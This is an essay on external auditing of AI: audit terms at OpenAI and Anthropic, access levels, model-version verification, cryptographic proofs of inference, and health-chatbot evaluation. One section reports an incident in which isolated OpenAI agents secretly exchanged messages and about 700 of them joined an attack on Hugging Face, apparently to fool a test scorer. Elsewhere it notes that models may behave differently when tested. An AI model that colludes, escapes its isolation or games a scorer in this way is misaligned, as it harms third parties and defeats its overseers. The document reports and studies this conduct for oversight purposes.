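OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and thinks the pilot plausibly satisfies the White House accord, but not Altman's pledge of 12 September. Six people with four months may get further with a narrow scope of four subjects than by trying to understand a whole company, but they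 can't follow a lead outside that scope unless OpenAI agrees.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR has critics too. Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. In financial auditing, an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest.

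The lack of a veto partly addresses the objection from Gyges, who was writing a month before Anthropic published its terms, because METR can disclose anything alarming it finds. But Anthropic invited METR in voluntarily, whereas a bank can't dismiss its examiner. The comparison with banks therefore makes the arrangement look stronger than it is, at least until a law or regulator backs it.

### Six days at OpenAI

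An investigation from the previous summer shows how much the terms can matter. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation on a hacking test found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how to fool the test's automated scorer. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what they found in six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

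The three researchers and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had, how they reasoned and whether they tried to conceal their actions. One question, whether the design of the hacking test had contributed to the incident, was included at OpenAI's request. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the quality of the company's own investigation and planned remedies, and whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. Readers can therefore learn a great deal about the agents from the report, but very little about whether OpenAI had been careless.

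METR charged no fee because its policy is not to take payment for such assessments, but the researchers used about $400,000 worth of free credits for OpenAI's models. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. According to the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from the redactions noted in the text.

The evidence also came from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues could request data but not search the company's systems, and they couldn't query the unreleased model behind about 95 percent of the agents. OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't either. OpenAI selected the first set of about 285 agent transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion. Wijk and colleagues later received 1,196 transcripts, partly overlapping with the first set. A simple search for use of the message board had found these. They tested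 OpenAI's evidence for gaps by taking 100 random messages from the board and looking for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board. Even so, about 7 percent of the transcripts contained commands that the agents had faked, apparently as small experiments.

There was far too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to analyse it. About 5 percent of the agents in the incident ran on the same model. Wijk and colleagues write that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and that they cannot rule out that it lied to them. This analysis would score 0 or 1 on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale for shared technology, whatever one thinks of the three people in charge. An open model from another developer,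 running on OpenAI's machines, could have given a second analysis without the transcripts being sent elsewhere.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, call this the sole external investigation of the breach. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company also engaged the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but as an adviser. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their scope.

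The original plan was for two days, but OpenAI, to its credit, invited the researchers back twice when their data proved inadequate and let them talk to nine of its staff in some depth. The researchers call the exercise an excellent precedent. It is an excellent precedent for cooperation during a crisis, but a less good one for how to investigate a company, because OpenAI was allowed to rule out questions about its own conduct.

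### Why companies set limits, and how auditors reply

Companies have real secrets to protect. Anthropic says some safety information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Goyal and colleagues also cite privacy, and note that even ordinary access to a model can let people extract training data or copy some of its abilities. Brundage and colleagues mention export controls, which may restrict what foreign nationals can see, and the worry that an auditor with several clients could carry information from one to another.

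Auditors reply that other industries already share confidential information safely. In company mergers, for example, a "clean team" can read a rival's confidential files because it takes no part in decisions where the information would create a conflict. Brundage and colleagues suggest similar methods for AI, including work on company premises, monitored laptops and contracts that make auditors liable for leaks. They also want to keep the company from watching the tests, since it could then train its next model to pass them.

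Another reply is that limited access does not address the main problem. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that no test of a finished model could have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Models can do damage inside the company before release, a finished model may recognise that it is being tested, and much depends on the company's own monitoring. OpenAI says it has supported outside tests of early model versions since GPT-4, and that outside teams apply their own methods. That answers part of the complaint, but evaluators cannot learn from an early version of a model how well the company monitors the agents it runs.

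Apollo Research has an interest in this argument because it was applying to do the work. Deep access also comes with less independence, a drawback that embedded evaluators are less likely to discuss. Goyal and colleagues contrast a small group of embedded evaluators, who see a lot, with a larger group of outside auditors, who see less but are more independent. If the public relied only on embedded evaluators, it would have few ways to tell whether they had become too close to the companies they evaluate.

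Protecting trade secrets can justify removing a paragraph on how a model was trained. It is much harder to see why it would require a company to rule out, in advance, any question about whether its safeguards worked.

### Who accredits the auditors

Accreditation means that a recognised body has assessed the auditor. Apart from the AI Act's notified bodies, the main instrument is ISO/IEC 42006:2025, an international standard for organisations that audit and certify AI management systems, meaning the way a company organises its work on AI. Ghanem and Al-Bander note that the standard regulates impartiality but not whether auditors share technology with the audited system or whether anyone could have altered the evidence. It also concerns management systems, and a body that is good at auditing those may not know how to test a model for dangerous abilities.

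The UK government published a risk-management toolkit for public-sector AI in September 2026, alongside a roadmap for professionalising outside AI assurance. The toolkit recommends tests by people "independent from the AI project team", but according to Ghanem and Al-Bander it doesn't specify how independent they have to be. A department could therefore record the recommendation as met even if its testers use the same model as the system they are testing.

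Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for frontier auditors, with several tiers and specialities. They also want an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation, modelled on the US board that oversees the accountants of listed companies. Their level 2 calls for accredited auditors, but there is no scheme to accredit them yet.

Strict rules would also shrink a small profession, because many people with the right expertise own shares in the companies they would audit. Brundage and colleagues would bar anyone with a direct stake from leading an audit, but let them take other roles if they disclose that stake.

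## What access an auditor needs, and whether the tested system is the one in use

An auditor needs only a hiring tool's rankings to measure how often it ranks women below men with similar applications. To learn why, she may have to look inside the model or read about how the provider trained it. Her findings matter to job applicants only if employers are using the version she tested, and the provider may have changed it since.

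### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes four levels of access. The last column applies these levels to the hiring tool.

| Access | What the auditor can use | A claim it can help settle |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | The tool ranks women lower on a given set of applications |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each token | The tool came close to rejecting an applicant it accepted |
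| White-box | Weights, activations and the ability to train the model further | The model's activations contain no trace of an applicant's sex |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, source code, documentation, deployment details and the provider's own test results | The provider trained the tool on an unrepresentative group of people |

Outside-the-box access doesn't let the auditor run the model, so she also needs one of the other kinds of access. A provider that fears leaks can let auditors run white-box methods through an interface that never releases the weights. According to Casper and colleagues, making such an interface both flexible and secure is an open research problem.

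People who investigate incidents use "grey-box" differently. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) uses it to mean having the logs, prompts and records of an AI agent's actions, but not the model's weights. In the paper's example, a financial firm's AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm can reconstruct from its logs what the assistant read and did, but only the model's provider can check whether corrupted training data caused the behaviour. A regulator who sees only the outputs can reach no more than a low-confidence conclusion about the cause. A report of a "grey-box audit" should therefore list what the auditors saw.

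### Trading access for queries and computing power

Providers resist giving access because it puts their secrets at risk, whereas extra queries and computing power mostly cost money. Goyal and colleagues measured how far an auditor can make up for a lack of one with more of another. The auditor in their experiments is a probe, a neural network that learns an audit task from examples with known answers. They varied three resources:

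- **Access.** The probe sees only the model's output, then also its raw score or token probabilities, then its hidden layers one by one, starting with the layer closest to the output.
- **Data.** This is the number of queries the auditor can send.
- **Compute.** This is the number of parameters in the probe.

In one study, researchers trained a probe 64 times for each combination of access level and number of queries, using different random seeds, and drew lines connecting the combinations that gave equally good audits. If a line connects little access and many queries with more access and few queries, an auditor who can't get more access can ask for more queries instead.

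| | Estimating a fairness gap | Detecting substituted answers | Detecting lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| Query budget | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | At most 1,400 for each model | From 100 up to 3,000 for each model |
| Probe parameters | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |
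| What helped most | Queries and compute | Access | Access to one hidden layer |

The fairness gap is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups:

Δ = |E[f(x) | A = 1] − E[f(x) | A = 0]|

Here f(x) is the prediction for input x, A is the group, and E is the average. If a tool recommends 60 percent of men and 45 percent of women, the gap is 0.15. A larger probe reduced the average error of the estimated gap by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the probe had at least 10,000 parameters. More access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap depends only on the outputs, and the auditor's main difficulty is seeing enough of them.

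In the second task, the probe sees a query and a response and must decide whether the model gave that response to that query or to a different one. Goyal and colleagues measured success by AUROC, the chance that the probe rates a random substituted answer as more suspicious than a random genuine one. With outputs alone, the AUROC stayed at about 0.50, no better than guessing, however many queries or parameters the probe had, because a bare yes or no doesn't show which question it answers. The raw score added 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer 0.06, the first hidden layer 0.05, and the middle layer almost nothing. With full access, the AUROC was about 0.69, averaged over all budgets, including the smallest.

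The classifiers in these two tasks were tiny, with five numbers as input and fewer than 900 parameters, and they learned from randomly generated data. The largest probes were more than a hundred times the size of the models they audited, an advantage nobody auditing a frontier language model will have. A real hiring tool also reads free text, so its auditor has to choose which applications to send and how to score the replies. The result for fairness gaps is a good reason to doubt that access is always the limiting factor, but it doesn't show that a fairness audit of a language model can succeed without access.

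The lie-detection task used real language models. A system prompt told each model either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user about statements it could otherwise judge correctly. The probe saw the question and the reply, but not the system prompt. Access to the last hidden layer raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. With that one layer, 100 transcripts gave an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.90 for 3,000 transcripts without it. With that layer and 3,000 transcripts, the AUROC reached 0.98.

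The benefit varied a lot between models. From the text alone, the probe reached 0.91 on Google's Gemma but only 0.78 on Mistral, and Mistral was the only model on which it kept gaining from deeper layers. A regulator who tested only Gemma could set an access requirement that is too low for Mistral.

The probes did much worse on kinds of lie that were not in their training data. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one of the new kinds, the model gave a different answer under pressure than in neutral conditions, and the probes scored only 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral. Extra training transcripts made performance on new kinds of lie slightly worse on average, perhaps because the probes had learned to recognise an instruction to lie instead of lying itself. An auditor who advertises a lie detector with an AUROC of 0.99 should therefore have to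 state which kinds of lie it was trained on.

Goyal and colleagues call their results a lower bound, since a better probe might do more with the same resources. However, their trade-off charts show the best of the 64 runs on the test data, and a real auditor could not count on getting that run.

### Whether black-box access is enough

When Google lobbied on a draft of the AI Act in 2021, it argued that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance, such as testing inputs and outputs, than access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. They point out that a finite number of queries can show that a fault exists but can't rule one out without further assumptions.

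Their example is an auditor who worries that a chatbot panders to its users' politics. She can send it thousands of messages from imaginary conservatives and liberals and find no difference in its answers, but the next message might still reveal one. If she could also show that nothing in the model's activations distinguishes the two groups, she would have much stronger evidence that it won't treat them differently.

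White-box access also permits stronger attacks, because the auditor can calculate which changes to an input will make the model more likely to fail. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 began as attacks that researchers had calculated on open models. By training the model a little further, an auditor can check whether the provider removed a harmful ability or only suppressed it. She can also test the model separately from its filters. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, a black-box tester can't tell whether the model or a filter blocked it, which matters if the provider sells the same model elsewhere without the filter.

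Casper and colleagues acknowledge that methods for interpreting a model's activations are still imperfect, so some of the stronger evidence is not yet available. Three of Casper's co-authors were at Apollo Research, which carries out audits that depend on access to a model's internals.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that black-box access is the minimum an auditor needs. It gives concrete evidence about the system under audit, works regardless of how the system is built, and carries fewer risks for the provider than deeper access. They leave open when an auditor needs more, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Cen later co-wrote the Goyal study, which begins to answer that question.

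How much access an auditor needs depends on the claim and on whether she wants to refute or confirm it. A journalist can refute the claim that a chatbot never gives medical advice with an account and one example of it doing so, but someone who has to certify that claim needs far more access. The AI Act lets notified bodies access a model's parameters only as a last resort. This suits measuring a disparity but is less suitable for confirming that a face-recognition system has no hidden weakness.

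### Comparing the outputs of two versions

Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks, because providers keep adjusting their models and the software around them. They want findings to lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold, which requires someone to notice that the system has changed. Models may also behave differently when tested, and confirming that the tested model is the one in use would not reveal this.

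The cheapest check compares outputs. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test that needs only black-box access to the served model and a sample of text from the version it is supposed to be. It works as follows:

1. The auditor sends the same 20 to 25 prompts to both versions and collects about ten completions per prompt from each.
2. She compares completions of the same prompt in pairs and counts the positions at which they have the same character or token.
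3. She calculates D = S₁₁ + S₂₂ − 2S₁₂. S₁₁ and S₂₂ are the average counts for pairs from the same version, and S₁₂ is the average for pairs with one completion from each.
4. She repeats the calculation many times on samples that all come from the reference version, to see how large D gets by chance.

If two completions from the same version match at 12 positions on average, but completions from different versions match at only 9, then D is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. If the versions were identical, D would be close to zero.

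The test detected altered models with a median probability of 77.4 percent at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. The alterations included watermarks and quantization (storing the weights with less precision to save money). The test was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights, a common and fairly harmless difference. It detected most swaps of one model for another every time, but only about three-quarters of swaps between closely related Llama models.

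In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models. Eleven produced text that differed statistically from the output of Meta's published weights. The output of Perplexity's version of one small Llama model differed from that of Meta's version about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. Each test cost less than a dollar, even for the largest model in the audit, which had 70 billion parameters.

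*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) later applied the test to unofficial services that claimed to offer newer models. It reports that one service's "GPT-5" differed from the official model on both mathematics and science questions. It also cautions that passing the test does not certify that a service is faithful, because the test covers only the prompts in the sample.

A failed test shows that the deployed model differs from the audited one, but not why. For example, the test could flag a lawful change if the provider added a watermark after the audit to comply with Article 50. The auditor also needs the audited version to compare against. Anyone can download Llama, but only the provider can supply a closed model. The auditor could instead collect reference completions during the audit and leave them with a regulator, who could repeat the comparison every month through an ordinary account.

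Newer tests improve on this one but share its main limitation. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) reports higher detection rates for open-weight models. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) concludes that token probabilities give the strongest evidence that software can obtain, but that no software method is reliable against a determined provider.

### Version records and signed logs

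A provider can also keep records that tie each answer to a version of the model. During the audit, the provider computes a hash of the weights and the auditor signs the hash. The provider's servers then write the hash of the current version into every log entry and sign the entry. This takes little computing power even for the largest models.

The signatures show that nobody has altered the log since the server signed it. If an investigator can hash the weights on the server, she can also confirm that they match the audited ones. But the log doesn't prove that the server used those weights for a given answer. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) observes that a signed receipt is a statement by the party whose honesty is in question. The hash also covers only the file that went into it, so the system prompt, the filters and any retrieved documents need their own records.

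Outsiders have less information. Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise them to save the outputs, the times and the version name that the service reports. But a provider can update a model without announcing it, and they list proof of the model version as an unsolved problem for anyone with only black-box access.

Special chips can strengthen the record by signing a statement of which software they ran. Song objects that this means trusting the chip's manufacturer instead, and that the method works only on particular processors, which don't include Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

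An auditor who holds the weights can also rerun the model to check its answers. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the server store a compact fingerprint of the model's activations for each answer, which the auditor can compare with the fingerprint from the rerun, allowing for small rounding differences. Song rightly dismisses such methods for ordinary customers of a closed model, who would need its weights, the full prompt and the random seed. An auditor working inside the company might have all three.

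### Proofs that a particular model gave an answer

Cryptography can let an auditor check which model produced an answer without trusting the provider or seeing the weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes the basic arrangement. The provider publishes a commitment, a short string that fixes the weights so that the provider can't later substitute others. For each answer, the provider also produces a proof that the committed weights produce that output from the given input. Anyone can check the proof with a program. A proof that reveals nothing else about the weights is called a zero-knowledge proof.

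Such a proof would settle Goyal and colleagues' second task without opening any hidden layers, because it ties the answer to the query.

Until recently, proving a model's computation took too long to be practical. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system called zkLLM that needed 803 seconds to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, plus 986 seconds to prepare the commitment. At that rate, proving a 2,000-token answer would take about 18 days. Two systems released in November 2026, Sable and Anthropic's FlashProve, are much faster. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents the Sable system and compares it with FlashProve.

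| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model shown | 400.7 billion parameters, of which each token uses about 16 billion | 32 billion parameters |
| Speed on one GPU | About 111 tokens a second, in batches | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds |
| Size of a proof | About 19 MB | About 141 MB |
| What one proof covers | One token, by default | The whole reply, including random sampling and where it stops |
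| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts FlashProve's overhead at 70 to 95 times the cost of ordinary use. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens without a proof, and costs 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens.

That is too expensive for every answer but affordable for a sample. Proofs for 300 randomly chosen replies of that length would cost about $19 with Sable. If all 300 proofs were valid, the auditor could be 95 percent confident that at most 1 percent of replies came from another model. She would have to choose the replies after the provider had served them. For now this works only with open-weight models, because Sable's proofs would gradually leak a closed model's weights.

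Both systems' proofs also cover a slightly different model from the one providers normally run. Language models usually calculate with floating-point numbers, and the rounding varies with the hardware and with how the server groups requests. A proof needs exact arithmetic, so FlashProve and Sable replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. In Solberg's tests on Qwen2.5-32B, the whole-number version's most likely next token matched the original's at 86.3 percent of positions. Two other Qwen models lost less than two percentage points on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic, so average quality falls only slightly. But a model that makes a different choice at about one position in seven could treat some job applicants differently. The provider would therefore have to serve the whole-number version, and the auditor would have to test it.

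Song tries to avoid this problem by leaving the served model unchanged and proving that a random sample of its calculations is correct, within a tolerance for rounding. The guarantee therefore covers only large departures from the committed model. A proof for a model with just 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time.

Sampling can be far faster than a full proof if the provider accepts some disclosure. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a protocol that commits to all the activations of a 7-billion-parameter model in 5.8 milliseconds, whereas zkLLM takes 388 seconds to prove the same model's computation. The checker then sees the activations and weights along only one path through the network, so a single check is weaker evidence than a full proof.

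A valid proof doesn't show whether the committed model is safe, accurate or fair. It also doesn't cover filters or other software that changes the answer after the model produces it.

### Proofs that a model is fair

Some researchers have tried to prove fairness itself. *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) issues fairness certificates for simple neural networks without revealing their weights. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) proposes a scheme in which the provider commits to a model and a dataset, then proves that the model meets a fairness measure on that dataset. If the dataset contains few older applicants, the certificate is weak evidence that the model treats them fairly.

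*FairZK* (2025) calculates fairness from the model's parameters and some aggregate information about the inputs, so it doesn't rely on a particular dataset. It produced a proof for a model with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds. Qwen2.5-32B is nearly 700 times larger, and it writes text instead of giving each applicant a score. This kind of proof also assumes a particular fairness measure, so an equality body that rejects the measure has no reason to accept the certificate.

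For a language model, it seems more practical to measure fairness from the outputs and ask for a proof that each output came from the committed model. Employers could then check that their rankings came from the model the auditor had tested. The proofs would not show whether the auditor's test applications resembled real ones.

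## What it would mean to ground tests in real-world use

An auditor who has confirmed that she tested the version in use still has to show that her test resembles the way people use it. The usual test of a language model is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers that a program can score. A chatbot may answer 95 percent of the questions on a medical exam correctly and still give poor advice to someone with chest pain, who won't describe it the way an exam question would.

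Health advice is a useful example because researchers have studied it closely and many people turn to AI for it. According to *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (2026), about a third of US adults said in March 2026 that they use AI for health information or advice.

### Why a benchmark score may not describe a system in use

*Dimensions of Generative AI Evaluation Design* (Dow, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) lists the choices that shape a test, including where the inputs come from, how the user and system interact, how long the test lasts and how it is scored. A test can differ from ordinary use in any of these.

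Exam questions supply the relevant facts and often a choice of answers, whereas a patient might write "felt off since Tuesday, is it stress?" and leave out the symptom that matters. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this difference the "preformulation gap", because tests on ready-made cases skip the stage at which the patient and the chatbot work out what the problem is.

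Users also differ in what they do with an answer, and even experts can be misled. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians made 736 paired decisions with a model's help, without knowing beforehand that some of its answers were wrong. The help made them more accurate overall but also led them to rely on wrong answers. A benchmark that estimates a model's error rate doesn't measure how often doctors notice the errors.

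The software around the model also matters, because a chatbot may have a system prompt, web search and filters that a test through the developer interface leaves out. Finally, a benchmark usually counts every question equally, although missing a case of meningitis is far worse than sending someone with a cold to the doctor.

*AI medical chatbots* (Salisbury, 2026) compares the problem to drugs that work in a test tube but not in patients. AI developers have run comparatively few equivalents of patient trials. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found that, by December 2023, fewer than 6 percent of generative AI evaluations considered how people interact with the system.

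### From a broad concept to a measurement

A regulator testing the claim that a chatbot "gives safe health advice" can't observe safety directly, so it has to measure something observable as a proxy. Construct validity is how well a test measures what it is said to measure.

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that social scientists have dealt with this problem for over fifty years when measuring ideology and democracy, which are just as abstract and contested. They adapt a political science framework that separates a broad concept, its precise definition, the instruments that measure it and the resulting measurements.

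The broad concept covers everything people might mean by safe health advice, such as never suggesting a dangerous dose, recognising emergencies, not frightening healthy people, or not encouraging someone to depend on a chatbot instead of a doctor.

The regulator then chooses a definition, which might be that adults who describe their symptoms to the chatbot in their own words then choose a level of care at least as urgent as a panel of doctors would choose from the same facts. Choosing less urgent care than the panel is called under-triage, and choosing more urgent care is called over-triage. The definition also needs a limit on over-triage, since otherwise a chatbot that sent everyone to hospital would pass. It leaves out drug doses and emotional dependence. Wallach and colleagues want to keep this step separate from the technical work so that patients, doctors and others without technical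 training can object to such omissions before anyone builds the test.

The instruments come next, including the scale, the scorers' instructions, and the rule for combining scores. Harada (2026), in *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, used a scale of ten actions, from watchful waiting to calling an ambulance. Harada also found that settings that made the model's answers more consistent did not stop it from under-triaging urgent cases, so consistency alone would be a poor measure of safety.

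To apply the instruments, the regulator has to say which conversations the result should cover and how to sample them. A sample of conversations with English-speaking adults wouldn't support a claim about Polish teenagers.

Finally, the regulator checks whether the measurements mean what they should. Wallach and colleagues offer seven kinds of evidence, which would raise these questions about the health test:

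| Kind of validity | Question about the health test |
|---|---|
| Face | Does it look reasonable to doctors and patients? |
| Content | Does it cover the important dangers, and do the scoring rules match the definition? |
| Convergent | Do its results agree with those of an established test of the same thing? |
| Discriminant | Do its results differ from measures of something else, such as a cautious tone? |
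| Hypothesis | Do its results fit what doctors already know about which cases are hard? |
| Predictive | Do users of low-scoring chatbots get treatment later? |
| Consequential | What would providers change to raise their scores, and would that help patients? |

An indicator that is easy to count can have very poor discriminant validity. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) counted how often models told people to consult a professional in answers about mental health, and describes such statements as "a house style rather than a property of the question". GPT-3.5 Turbo made them in 93.0 percent of 855 responses, Claude Opus 5 in 84.9 percent and Claude Opus 4.5 in 63.5 percent. The audit also covered advice to clinicians, who have little need for such a reminder. If the count were used to measure safety, GPT-3.5 Turbo, by far the oldest of the three, would rank above both Claude models.

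More careful tests can also give different results. A study in *Nature Medicine* reported that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 51.6 percent of emergencies. That figure came from 64 responses to variants of only four cases, and the prompt told the model to pick one of four letters and ask no questions. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the study's 60 basic cases to six other models (ChatGPT Health was not available in their region) and varied the wording and the answer format.

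| Format | Answers in the accepted range, 60 cases | Under-triage, four emergency cases |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, answer by letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Message in a patient's style, answer in free text | 78.7% | 50% |
| Message in a patient's style, answer by letter | 84.4% | 21% |

Every answer behind the seemingly alarming 50 percent recommended same-day care. The scale had no such option, so the AI judges scored these answers as "within 24–48 hours" instead of "emergency department now". The score obscures the medical question of whether same-day care is safe enough for a severe asthma attack.

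A different asthma case in the same paper gave the opposite result. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text answers but in none of the 25 where it chose a lettered option, while two Claude models got it right every time in both formats. A regulator therefore can't fix the problem just by requiring free-text answers. The answer key was also open to dispute. When a doctor reviewed 15 contested answers, the doctor's own choice fell within the accepted range for only six.

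The framework doesn't establish when a test is valid enough. Wallach and colleagues acknowledge there is no definitive answer and ask for stronger evidence where more is at stake. When the law requires a test, someone other than the provider should decide how much evidence is enough.

### A model alone and a model with people

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) is the best-known comparison of a model alone with the same model used by people. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the right level of care, from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that a person in each scenario should consider.

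The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to use one of three models or to a control group. Members of the control group could use whatever method they normally would at home, and most searched the internet. Participants read a scenario, chose a level of care and named the conditions behind their choice. Each group gave 600 responses between August and October 2024.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
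|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chooses the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants with a chatbot named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2 percent. The control group chose the right level of care about as often and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

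In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out facts the model needed. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and participants were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct ones. Two participants described a bleed around the brain in very similar words. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

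Tests without human participants would not have predicted these failures. The models sometimes scored above 80 percent on exam questions about a condition that fewer than 20 percent of their users identified. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with patients simulated by GPT-4o. The simulated patients did better than real people and varied much less, and their scores for naming conditions were unrelated to those of real participants with the same model and scenario.

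Part of the gap between models and people may come from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if it included one correct condition, which favours a model that lists many conditions over a person who names one or two. The scoring doesn't explain why people with a chatbot did worse than the control group. The participants were imagining an illness, and someone in real pain might give more detail, or panic and give less.

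These models are from 2024, so the scores are out of date. Newer studies change the method as well as the model, so they are poor replications. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested GPT-5.5 and two other models on respiratory questions. GPT-5.5 did best, but all three made major safety errors, and the test involved no patients. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) used simulated patients for 60 difficult cases. Resident physicians diagnosed 48 percent correctly and AI 27 percent. The paper proposes interactive benchmarks as a step before expensive studies with people. That would save money, but Bean's results are a good reason to check the simulated patients against real ones first.

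*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative newer study. Between June 2025 and April 2026, Google let 13,917 users of its Fitbit app discuss their own symptoms with one of five chatbots, assigned at random. One chatbot, running on Gemini 2.0 Flash, let the user lead the conversation. The other four were instructed to interview the user before settling on a diagnosis, and their accuracy was on average 27.6 percent higher.

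This suggests some of the failures Bean and colleagues found come from how a chatbot runs the conversation, which a provider can improve with a better system prompt. Auditors should therefore test the product with the same system prompt that users get. However, Breda and colleagues counted the chatbot as successful if the true diagnosis was among its five suggestions. They had no control group without AI, and their accuracy measure doesn't cover whether users understood the suggestions or went to the right place for care. Only 1,228 participants, about 9 percent, reported a diagnosis from a clinician, so the researchers could not check the chatbot's accuracy for the rest.

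### Collecting evidence from real use

Weidinger and colleagues, who include researchers at Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Anthropic, want AI evaluation to mature as drug and car safety testing did. They propose that tests should track performance in real use, researchers should keep revising the measures, and public institutions should pay for shared tools and enforce standards. Car safety measures were revised in this way in Europe, where "crashworthiness" originally concerned the people inside the car and later came to include pedestrians and cyclists.

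They also want results from real use to improve the tests run before release. If monitoring showed that a model writes working code that users often misunderstand, developers could add a test of the code's readability.

There are several ways to get such results, and they differ in who can use them and what they mean for privacy.

| Evidence | Who can collect it | Main privacy limit |
|---|---|---|
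| Sample of usage logs | The provider, or an auditor it admits | Users didn't write for researchers, and a rare illness can identify someone even without a name |
| Field trial | The provider in its own app; outsiders with access to the model | Participants must agree to share health details |
| Incident reports | Regulators, providers or public databases | Details that make a report useful may identify the patient |
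| Donated conversations | Anyone who can recruit users | Donors can't consent for relatives they mention |
| Monitoring after release | The provider continuously; outsiders at intervals | It means collecting sensitive conversations indefinitely |

**Usage logs** contain what people really ask. Their main drawback is the expert time they require. Breda's team spent over 250 hours of clinicians' time on 517 cases, or about half an hour each. A random sample also contains few examples of rare dangers. Breda and colleagues cite a finding that nearly 20 percent of health conversations with AI concern symptoms or a condition. A sample of 10,000 health conversations would therefore include about 2,000 of these and, if one in 100 of them is an emergency, only 20 emergencies. If the chatbot mishandled two of the 20, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 32 percent. An auditor would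 do better to have software pick out likely emergencies, sample those more heavily and correct for the oversampling afterwards, although the software may miss the vaguest messages.

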